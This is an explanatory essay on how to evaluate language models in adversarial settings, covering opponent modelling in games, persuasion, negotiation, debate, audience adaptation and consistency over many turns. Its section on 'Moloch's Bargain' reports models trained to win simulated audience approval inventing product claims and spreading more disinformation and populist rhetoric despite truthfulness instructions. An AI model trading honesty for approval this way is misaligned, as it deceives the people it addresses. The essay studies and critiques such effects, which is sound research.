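A model can win a game or an argument without working out anything about the other side. It may have a habit that suits the opponent, it may talk better, or the opponent may be easy to beat. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives an example from a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time but chose the best move 87% of the time, because defecting is always the best answer to random moves and the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

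### Four things to measure

A model might be the seeker in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, an attic and a cellar. It gains a point when it finds the opponent and loses one when it looks in the wrong place. An evaluator can measure four things.

| Measure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Belief inference | The hider thinks there is a 70% chance that the seeker will look in the attic |
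| Prediction of the next move | The hider will therefore choose the cellar with a probability of, say, 80% |
| Choice of the best reply | The seeker should look in the cellar |
| Payoff | The seeker gains 0.6 points a round on average (0.8 − 0.2) |

A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. A seeker who gives the cellar only a 55% chance has made a poor forecast, but will still look there and earn the same 0.6 points.

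Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to others. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) use "literal" theory of mind for predicting what others will do and "functional" theory of mind for adapting to it. Many of the open models they tested predicted a partner's behaviour well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner followed a very simple rule.

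Each measure also needs its own baseline. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores models' stated beliefs and their moves at every decision in several card, dice and board games. A random move is a best reply to the stated belief 50% of the time in Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. A model that found the best reply half the time would therefore be no better than chance in Kuhn poker but well above chance in Liar's Dice.

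### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) uses hide-and-seek to examine all four measures. The opponents are small programs, so the researchers know exactly what each one believes and how likely it is to make each move. Some follow a fixed habit, such as repeating a winning move and switching after a loss. Others learn, the simplest by estimating how often the model picks each place. More advanced learners assume that the model is also learning, and try to predict what it expects them to do.

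The researchers ran three kinds of test. In live play, a model usually played 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent. In fixed-history tests, it read the record of a match and forecast the next move, so its own choices couldn't change the evidence. In the third kind, the researchers told the model something it would normally have to infer.

Larger models did not consistently do better in live play. Against one of the more advanced learners, Qwen2.5-3B averaged −4.9 points a match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B averaged −13.0 and −16.1. A player who tossed a coin every round would average zero against any opponent. The larger model's score of −13.0 as seeker means it won only 37% of its rounds, so the opponent was evidently predicting its moves.

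Yet in one set of 20 matches against the program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss, the same 72B model averaged 48 points out of 50. A seeker can score this well without understanding the opponent, just by alternating between the attic and the cellar. If the seeker finds the hider in the attic, the hider has lost, so it switches to the cellar, where the seeker looks next. The same thing happens in every later round, so the seeker loses at most one round and scores at least 48.

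Xie and colleagues score forecasts by squared error, averaged over many rounds. If the true probability of the cellar is 0.8 and the model forecasts 0.6, the error is (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A player who knows nothing and always guesses 0.5 would have an error of 0.09. A model that can't beat this constant guess on average has shown no useful knowledge of the probabilities.

Training can raise the payoff without producing good forecasts. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, its average payoff as seeker against the advanced learner rose from −13.5 to +2.3. A version trained to write out its prediction before moving also played better. But in a small test on six recorded matches, that version's forecasts of the opponent's next move had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for the constant guess.

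GPT-5.4 had similar trouble with beliefs. It read 24 recorded matches without being told what kind of opponent it was watching, and estimated the probability that the opponent assigned to each of the other player's moves. Its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant guess, which corresponds to typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points. The constant guess did well because the opponents' beliefs rarely moved far from 50%. GPT-5.4 may therefore have noticed some real changes in belief but exaggerated them. An evaluator can distinguish this from noticing no changes by also reporting the correlation between the model's estimates and the true beliefs.

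The recorded matches did contain useful evidence for predicting the next move. A predictor that the researchers trained on other matches of this kind had an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favors the predictor, because GPT-5.4 had no such training.

When given the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate, GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%). Beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement came from the content of the belief and not just from an extra line in the prompt. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief, but this is much easier than inferring one. Someone who knows that the hider expects a search of the attic needs only a simple rule to look in the cellar. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches.

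The study found that measuring a model's forecasts by asking for them during a contest can change how it plays. When GPT-5.4 had to write down its estimate of the opponent's strategy, a forecast, and the best reply before moving, it gained about 9 points a match as hider against the advanced learner. Qwen2.5-32B, given a similar format, lost between 27 and 32 points a match against the program with the win-and-loss habit. A written forecast also doesn't necessarily guide the move. Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had named as best, but as seeker that move was the correct reply to its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions.

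A model may also contain better information than its written answers show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models (probes) to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers inside three openly available models. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers in four of five tests, and acting on what they found would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. So a poor written answer is good evidence that the model won't use the information, but weaker evidence that it lacks the information.

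Xie and colleagues' game has only two moves and no conversation, so its results apply only indirectly to dialogue. People in an argument often say what they want, sometimes lie about it, and aren't limited to a short list of replies. The study is more useful as an example of how to separate the four measures than as an estimate of how well GPT-5.4 would understand a human opponent.

### Werewolf with a Jester

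In ordinary Werewolf, suspicious behaviour suggests that a player is a werewolf, so villagers can do well by voting out whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out. The Jester therefore tries to look guilty, and if it wins, the villagers and the werewolves both lose. A player who treats all suspicious behaviour the same way will often vote for the wrong person.

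Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, with one model playing every role in each game. The roles were six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester. The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In half the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked in earlier ones. The notes seemed to help the Jester in the DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama games, although ten games per model in each condition are too few to be sure.

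As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 of these games, compared with 35% of similar games that included the Jester.

GPT-4.1's werewolves made the clearest mistake by helping to vote the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, which lost them the game at once. A werewolf knows who its partner is, so it also knows that anyone else who looks very guilty must be either an innocent player or the Jester. The prompts also warned every role that a suspicious player might be the Jester. The same named player was always the Jester in these games, but shuffling the roles did not fix the problem. With shuffled roles and the Jester's notes, the werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 93% of games.

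It is less clear that the villagers misunderstood anything. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts and guess each player's role. It recognised the Jester 25% of the time, the same as random guessing among four roles. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain nothing to distinguish a Jester from a werewolf. If so, villagers who understood the Jester's incentives perfectly could have voted more cautiously but couldn't have known whom to vote for, and some of their losses may be due only to the game having become harder.

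Mittal also counts it as self-sabotage when the werewolves kill the Jester at night. That is debatable because, although the kill brings them no closer to outnumbering the village, it removes a player who could beat them outright.

The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well avoid these mistakes. The design will still be useful because evaluators can apply it to other dialogues. For example, a buyer who keeps complaining about the price usually wants a discount, but some are looking for an excuse to walk away and won't stay for one. A negotiator that always cuts the price in response to complaints would do well with the first kind of buyer but fail to detect the second.

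### Opponents with known aims in conversation

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing opponent modelling in a real conversation. A persuader has to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. The target likes some outcomes, dislikes others and knows only some of each proposal's effects. The persuader knows all the effects and decides which to disclose. The researchers designed the games so that disclosing two particular facts would win the target over, but disclosing everything would make it choose a different proposal.

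In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal for its own values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but revealed nothing unless asked. The persuader could see the target's values and information in half the games and had to ask about them in the rest.

| Persuader | Success when the target's values and knowledge were visible | Success when they were hidden |
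|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

With the target's values hidden, o3 did no better than disclosing facts at random, which would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 a game compared with 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5), which made it more likely to reveal something it should have held back.

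The program is an unusually unhelpful partner, and o3's failure could be due to poor planning as much as poor understanding. But the later experiments suggest that o3, a model from April 2025, seldom needed to understand what people wanted in order to persuade them. When people took the program's place and played with assigned values, o3 succeeded in 51% of the games with hidden values, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though the difference could be due to chance. The program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games if it had received the same information. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they wanted, and apparently also because they often accepted the persuader's proposal when they lost nothing by doing so.

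The opposite failure, knowing what the other side wants but not benefiting from it, appears in bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they took in this information early and accurately. But when only the seller had it, the seller did slightly worse than without it, and the buyer did better. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return.

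The final deals also depended more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. They were no more efficient when each side had to state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange. So if a model plays no better after learning its opponent's aim, the evaluator can't assume that the model had already worked out the aim, because it may be bad at using that information.

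Forecasts of what someone will say next are hard to score fairly. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a description of a speaker's state of mind in a real conversation and four possible continuations. Gemini 3 Pro picked the real continuation about 83% of the time and GPT-5 about 16%, while random guessing would give 25%. Nearly all the models, including GPT-5, were much better at describing a speaker's state of mind from the conversation.

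The low forecasting scores depend heavily on the wrong options, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the right one. When unrelated continuations replaced them, GPT-5's score on counselling conversations rose from 15% to 95%. A score well below chance suggests that something about the wrong options led the models to choose them. The models also weren't given the conversation, which a debater or negotiator always has. Still, a professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample, so the task is possible.

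Some recent models plan well around other people's beliefs when the situation is clearly defined. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to give others certain true or false beliefs through actions rather than words. GPT-5 completed about 80% of these tasks, more than the human participants did.

### Preparing for an opponent's arguments

Wang and colleagues built a debating system, TreeDebater, that prepares for a debate as people often do, by listing what the other side might say. A language model writes several possible main claims, the likely counterarguments to each, replies to those counterarguments, and so on. They call this branching plan a rehearsal tree. Two small models score how strongly each argument supports its own side and how much it weakens the argument it answers.

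The system then calculates the strength of each claim after allowing for the opponent's best answer. If *x* is an argument and *c* is a counterargument to it,

*f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − γ × max *f*ₖ₋₁(*c*)

Here *f*₀ is an argument's own score, *k* is the number of replies to look ahead, and "max" means that the opponent picks the strongest counterargument. The decay γ reduces the effect of a counterargument, since the opponent may not actually make it. With a decay of 0.5, two claims might compare as follows:

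| | Own score | Best counterargument | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Claim B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

Claim A sounds better, but claim B is the safer choice because the opponent has no good answer to it. Looking one reply further ahead can reverse this choice. If the debater has a reply scored at 0.6 to the counterargument against claim A, that counterargument's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and claim A's score rises to 0.65. TreeDebater looks ahead as far as the remaining turns allow.

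The scoring models sorted arguments into three levels of impact and matched human ratings only 67% of the time for support and 72% for attack, so a difference of 0.1 between two claims in these figures means little.

Wang and colleagues report that the rehearsal trees contained more than half of the moves available during the debates. This works as a forecast score, but it rewards long lists, since a system that listed every conceivable argument would get a perfect score. An evaluator should compare it with the score of another list of the same length. The trees also contain arguments that anyone might make about the motion, so the score reflects preparation for the topic more than understanding of a particular opponent.

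Other systems try to model the individual. *ToMAP* (2025) adds a component that estimates the persuadee's attitude. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model reads earlier negotiations with the same opponent and imitates that opponent to help the negotiator choose its reply.

In the human evaluation, TreeDebater faced another debating system, Agent4Debate, with both running on the same model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, listeners who compared single speeches preferred TreeDebater's 45% of the time and Agent4Debate's 28%. With DeepSeek-V3, they preferred TreeDebater's 50% of the time and Agent4Debate's 20%. The remaining comparisons were ties. In full debates with Gemini, 46% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the shifts were 40% and 30%.

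The full debates are weak evidence. The Gemini result covers four motions, with two debates on each and three listeners per debate, so it probably amounts to 11 votes against 3. In the DeepSeek debates, the same side won on four of the seven motions, whichever system argued for it. Listeners in these debates also rated TreeDebater's rebuttals slightly lower than its rival's (3.71 against 3.81 out of 5), although anticipating the opponent should help most in rebuttals.

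The evaluation also can't show how much the rehearsal trees contributed, because TreeDebater has other components, including a simulated audience that suggests revisions and a component that keeps each speech within the time limit. Agent4Debate often ran over the limit, and the researchers then cut off the end of its speeches. An evaluator could isolate the effect of anticipation by removing only the rehearsal trees and having people judge the debates again. Both underlying models date from around the start of 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would debate.

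### A test for dialogue

An evaluator can combine these methods in a test that works for most adversarial conversations. Suppose the model plays a tenant negotiating a lease, and another language model plays the landlord. The landlord has a private aim, such as a long lease, a quick move-in date or the highest possible rent. The evaluator randomises the aim for each conversation, so the tenant can't succeed just through a habit that suits one kind of landlord. Some aims should give familiar remarks an unusual meaning, as the Jester's aim does with suspicious behaviour.

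After each message from the tenant, and before the landlord answers, the evaluator gives the transcript to a separate copy of the tenant model. The copy predicts what the landlord wants and how likely the landlord is to accept, refuse, make a counteroffer or change the subject. The evaluator must keep these predictions out of the conversation, because writing a forecast can change how a model negotiates.

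To score the forecast, the evaluator can have the landlord answer the same message 20 times. If it makes a counteroffer in 14 of the 20 replies, the true probability is about 0.7, and a forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01. The evaluator should compare the average error over many messages with the error of a constant guess, such as the share of counteroffers across all conversations. A small model trained on similar conversations is a more demanding comparison. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the task predicted negotiators' priorities much better than a 70-billion-parameter model that had only received instructions.

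The evaluator then runs new conversations in which the tenant knows the landlord's true aim, and others in which it receives a false one. If the true aim helps and the false one doesn't, the tenant is using the information and not just responding to a longer prompt. Together with the forecasts, the results can be read as follows:

| Forecasts without help | Results without help | Effect of supplying the true aim | Likely explanation |
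|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Small | The model works out the aim and uses it |
| Good | Poor | Small | The model understands the landlord but bargains badly |
| Poor | Poor | Large | The model can use the aim but can't infer it |
| Poor | Good | Small | The model succeeds in some other way, such as by fluency |

To detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, the test needs about 400 conversations with the aim hidden and another 400 with it supplied, by the rule used earlier for persuasion trials.

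People can also play the landlord if the evaluator assigns them an aim and pays them for achieving it, but they may not stick to it. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values because the target's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't fit those values. So before the conversation starts, evaluators should check that people understand their aim.

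## Testing whether a model responds to its audience

An opponent may hide what it wants, but an audience usually shows how it is reacting by laughing, looking bored, asking questions or disagreeing. Responding to an audience takes three skills that tests often merge: writing for a known audience, predicting its reaction and changing course. A comedian booked for a dentists' conference uses the first when she writes jokes that dentists should enjoy, and the second when she guesses which joke will get the biggest laugh. She uses the third when her opening joke about root canals meets silence, so she drops her other two root canal jokes and talks about the hotel instead.

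Most tests cover only whether a model adapts to what it knows about its audience beforehand, not whether it changes course in response to replies. In the debates of Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 received personal data about its opponent before the debate began, so any benefit from the data doesn't show how well it handled the replies. Votes taken before and after a debate can't isolate the effect of changing course either, because the second vote comes after the debaters have finished.

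Some tests measure only how well a model predicts an audience's reaction. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025) gave models transcripts of stand-up comedy and asked which lines had drawn laughter. Scored on how closely their choices matched the actual lines, leading models got just over 50% and people got 40.7%. Both had only the text, without the comedian's voice or timing. TreeDebater's simulated audience is also meant to predict reactions. To test whether a model adapts to its audience, an evaluator has to record the audience's reaction during the exchange and look at what the model does next.

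### Belief at every turn

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a web platform that records reactions in this way. People rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued for whichever side they leaned against. They rated their agreement again after each of GPT-5's messages, usually four, and once more at the end. The study analysed 255 such rounds, each with a different person.

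GPT-5 persuaded people on standard debating topics, on decisions from their own lives and in spoken conversation. In all three groups, people's views shifted significantly more than in a control group that chatted about something else, although the published group sizes imply that the control group had only nine people.

The researchers sorted 84 of the rounds by how belief changed over time and found two patterns. In 44 rounds people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other 40 they ended about 44 points closer. The average over all 84 would be about 23 points, which describes neither group. Before-and-after ratings would reveal this split if researchers published every person's change, but wouldn't show when people moved. People in the second group moved a long way early on and then partly back, so GPT-5's later messages may have added nothing to the shift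 or even reduced it. A researcher who recorded only the final rating would credit the whole conversation.

The evidence for the two patterns is limited. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Asking for a rating after every message may also make people settle on an answer.

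The researchers then built a simulated listener to reproduce these changes. The listener has a small network of related beliefs for each claim. For example, someone's view on whether social media make people stupid may depend on whether they think short videos damage attention. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments, and a program raises or lowers the probability of each belief that an argument is relevant to. The language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

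GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations with each kind of listener and scored how human the listener seemed. The structured listener scored 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0 and an ordinary language model playing the listener 64.7. These scores show that the conversations looked human to another language model, which is weaker evidence than predicting what people do. In a more direct test with 76 people and a single claim, the structured listener's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary model's was 0.145. Predicting each person's beliefs from the beliefs of others who started with similar views gave an error of 0.151. The structured listener therefore had almost no advantage in predicting real people, as the researchers accept.

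The structured listener had a much clearer advantage in resisting bad arguments. The researchers tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The ordinary listener moved 7.6 points more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, while the structured listener moved 6.9 points less. In a comparison with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, bare repetition ranked second of the six persuaders with the ordinary listener and last with the structured one. An evaluator who used the ordinary listener would have judged four of the five models less persuasive than bare repetition.

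### Training on a simulated audience

A faulty listener does more damage when a developer trains a model to please it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 different people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience members' comments.

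The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the texts for deceptive or inflammatory content. These are the results for text feedback:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: share of contests won | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
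| Elections: share of contests won | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: share of contests won | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for approval "Moloch's Bargain".

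The paper's summary makes the tradeoff between sales and honesty look worse than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure reflects a 56.3% win rate against the untrained model, not actual purchases. It comes from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback. The summary's election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation and populism.

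The 14.0% increase is also about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked every pitch three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so there may have been no rise. The largest increase, 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media, is much better supported, because false posts rose from 17 to about 49. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 after the same training.

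Deception can't explain most of the gain in approval either. Llama's trained sales pitches won 55.9% of their contests, 5.9 points more than half. If every pitch flagged as misleading had won, instead of half of them, that would explain only 1.3 of those points. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, the models won mainly by writing pitches that the audience preferred for other reasons, and any loss of honesty was a side effect. Populist rhetoric, by contrast, appears in more than a quarter of the statements in the elections task, often enough that it could account for the whole gain there.

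El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The gains in approval were at least as large on average, but the harms changed. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Populist rhetoric rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. Most of these rises are small enough to be chance on their own, but together they are stronger evidence than there is for any of the other harms.

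The researchers also checked one result with people, who compared pairs of product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models. They preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers' taste in product descriptions resembled people's. The evidence doesn't cover voters or social media users, whom the researchers didn't test, or what happens after a purchase. A shopper who receives a plastic case can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou note that real users may punish invented claims in ways that the simulated audience could not.

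### Whether models change course

Training adjusts a model to its audience before a conversation begins. To adjust during the conversation, the model has to take in what the listener has just said, and models don't always do so. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examined spoken conversations in which a model supported an assigned position. When that position was anti-feminist, the model took up 91.7% of the reasons given by people who agreed with it but only 24.5% of those given by people who did not. The model's behaviour clearly depended on the listener, but it shifted towards avoiding objections. A test that only checked whether replies differed between listeners would count this as responsiveness.

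In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), simulated users asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for advice or information and then replied in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, asking for facts or venting. The models' persuasive techniques stayed largely the same across these styles. Appeals to logic were the most common technique in every style and appeared in 69% of the models' turns overall. The models seemed to adjust more to the topic than to the user. They offered encouragement in 53% of turns about mental health, compared with 20% overall. But they had no instructions to persuade, so they had little reason to switch tactics when a user resisted, and a label as broad as "appeal to logic" can cover very different replies.

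*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that models were much better at persuading a listener, Llama 3.1 8B, when they could adapt their strategy over several turns. Extra turns also let a model present more arguments, even if it ignores the replies. To separate the effect of adapting from the effect of presenting more arguments, an evaluator could give every persuader the same number of turns and, in half of the conversations, replace the listener's replies with replies from a different conversation.

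The closest test with people is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026), in which 24 people talked to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The model argued against an opinion they held. In half of the conversations, it received the measurements after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other half, it received neither.

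In the first two conversations, before people knew about the measurements, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Across all conversations, opinions moved towards the model's side in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

This is promising, but it doesn't show that the model identified people's emotions correctly. In a pilot test, judges who didn't know how the replies had been produced saw adaptation to an emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instructions, and in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The signals visibly changed the replies, but a racing heart can mean anger, interest or discomfort with the headset, and the model can adapt a reply to an emotion the person doesn't have. The replies were also blunter with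 the signals. About 68% contained a question, compared with 92% without the signals, and the blunter style alone may have made the model more persuasive.

The missing control would give the model the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate. If the model were just as persuasive, the advantage would come from the instructions or the style. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026), a study of explanations, lacks a similar control. Its system tracks a person's face through a webcam and can switch mid-answer to simpler words, an example or a summary. The 20 participants reported learning more than with an ordinary Llama 3 model, and spent 21% less time than with the non-adaptive systems. A version that switched styles at random moments would show whether tracking the face helped.

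### Comedy, improvisation and rap

Live comedians often change course during a show. One comedian interviewed for *Not Human, Funnier* said that when a joke gets a weak laugh, he moves on. The researchers built an online AI comedian that also adapted to its audience. When viewers pressed the laughter or applause button quickly, it told more jokes of the same kind, and when they were slow, it changed its material and pace.

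In the study, 32 people watched two comedy sets of 7 to 12 minutes each. On average, they rated a comedian that joked about being an AI 4.89 for humour and one with a simple prompt 3.72. Both comedians used the same system for reacting to the buttons, so the study compared their material and delivery but didn't measure the benefit of adapting to the audience. Some viewers said the simple version left them no time to respond, so counting laughs would have favoured the version with pauses regardless of how funny people found its jokes.

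Other recent evaluations have no live audience. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models by having LLM judges compare their written jokes. In a humour contest at SemEval-2026, a series of shared language-processing tasks, people chose between jokes by competing systems. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper by one of the teams, reports that it was easy to generate varied jokes but hard to pick the ones a particular audience would prefer. The team had planned to learn from the votes in a trial round, but the contest's procedure didn't allow it.

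Improvisation and roasts have live audiences, but people often do the adapting to them. *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a month of shows at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in which an actor spoke lines from a language model through an earpiece. A human operator chose which lines to send, so the operator or the actor may have been responsible for a good response to the audience. The review by Mirowski and colleagues also covers Comedy Bytes, a 2023 New York show with roasts and rap battles between human performers and avatars reading AI-written jokes. Its best example of a machine reacting on its own is Jon, a robot comedian that uses the audience's laughter to time its jokes. The roboticist Naomi Fitter has put Jon on stage since 2019. The reviewers suspect that audiences at some robot shows were partly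 rating the novelty.

None of these evaluations compares the same performer with and without the ability to react to its audience, so they don't test whether adapting during a performance makes it better. There seems to be no such test of stand-up, roasts or improvisation from 2025 or 2026.

In a 2026 study of Japanese rap battles, Mibayashi and colleagues measured what six viewers took away. Before watching, the viewers listed 254 opinions or points about the topics, and afterwards they listed 247 new ones. Viewers began undecided in 21 cases and ended up for or against the motion in 19 of them. They also rated the format 4.67 out of 5 for keeping them engaged until the end. A plain list of the same arguments might have taught them as much. Since no viewer could influence a battle, these results can only reflect how well the model wrote for an audience.

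A high entertainment score in the LLM Debate Benchmark doesn't show that a model could keep a restless crowd's attention, because the debaters have no audience to react to while they debate. The benchmark reports these scores separately and doesn't count them in its ratings, which is sensible, since an amusing debater may have the weaker case.

### A changed-reaction test

An evaluator can test whether a model adjusts to its audience by changing only the audience's reaction. For example, the evaluator could take transcripts of 100 comedy sets, cut each one off just after a punchline, and make two copies, one with a note that the audience laughed and one with a note that it stayed silent. The model writes the next line for both copies. Raters then see the transcript without the note, along with the two new lines, and judge which line followed the laughter.

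If the reaction made no difference to the model, raters would be right about 50 times. The standard error is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 68 correct matches are (68 − 50) / 5 = 3.6 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a result this good about once in 5,000 tests. The effect could still be modest, because raters who recognised the right line in 36 pairs and guessed in the other 64 would also get about 68 right. Each pair has to come from a different set, because ten raters judging the same pair don't provide ten independent results.

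A fitting change may still not help. A model that wrote "Tough crowd tonight" after every silence would make the raters' task very easy, and the audience might stay just as silent. The evaluator therefore needs a second experiment with new viewers, each watching alone so that one person's laughter doesn't set off another's. After the punchline, a computer notes whether the viewer laughed and randomly picks one of the two lines. Suppose these shares of viewers laugh at the new line:

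| | Viewer had laughed | Viewer had been silent |
|---|---|---|
| Line written after laughter | 40% | 22% |
| Line written after silence | 36% | 30% |

If half of the viewers laughed at the punchline, the two kinds of line do about equally well, at 31% and 33%. But lines that match the viewer's reaction get a laugh 35% of the time (the average of 40% and 30%), compared with 29% for lines that don't match, so the benefit of adapting is 6 percentage points. If the lines written after silence had done better with both kinds of viewer, they would have been better jokes, and the model could have told them to everyone. Detecting a 6-point difference would take nearly 1,000 viewers given matching lines and as many given lines that don't match.

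The same design works for persuasion, with ratings like those in PersuasionTrace replacing laughter. Suppose a model offers more statistics when a listener's agreement has risen and asks a question when it has stalled. The evaluator would randomly assign either the statistics or the question to listeners in both groups, then check whether the next rating rises more when listeners get the message the model would have chosen for them.

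## Testing whether a model holds up over many turns

A model can respond well to every message and still make a claim in its second turn that it contradicts in its eighth. But researchers have mostly studied short exchanges. The typical conversation in the trial with expert persuaders lasted six turns, and several of the tests below have only three or four.

An evaluator can count six kinds of failure, the first three from the transcript alone. Counting the others also requires a control conversation, a known right answer or a question put to the model.

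| Failure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Claims that conflict with something the same speaker said earlier |
| Repetition | The share of claims in a turn that restate the speaker's earlier ones and add nothing |
| Unanswered objections | The share of the opponent's main objections that get no reply |
| Yielding without reason | Right answers abandoned after a bad argument, compared with those abandoned when the model is only asked again |
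| Refusing a good reason | Wrong answers kept after a sound correction |
| False confidence | The stated chance of winning minus the share of debates won |

The number of contradictions and repetitions grows with the length of a debate even if the model gets no worse. A speaker who has made 10 claims has 45 pairs of claims that could conflict (10 × 9 / 2), and one who has made 40 has 780. Evaluators should therefore compare debates of equal length. They should also count repetitions in closing speeches separately, since those speeches are supposed to repeat earlier points. Raters should mark which objections are important before they see the reply, because a good debater may ignore a weak one.

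### Confidence during a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds. After each speech, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the debates with the same model on both sides.

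Only one debater can win, so their chances of winning should add up to 100%. If both claim 80%, the total is 60 points too high. This coherence check needs no judge, which was useful here because the six LLM judges often disagreed. But it can't show which debater is overconfident. If the two are equally good, each is overconfident by 30 points; if one really has an 80% chance, the other is overconfident by 60.

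| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Average excess for a pair at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 67 points |
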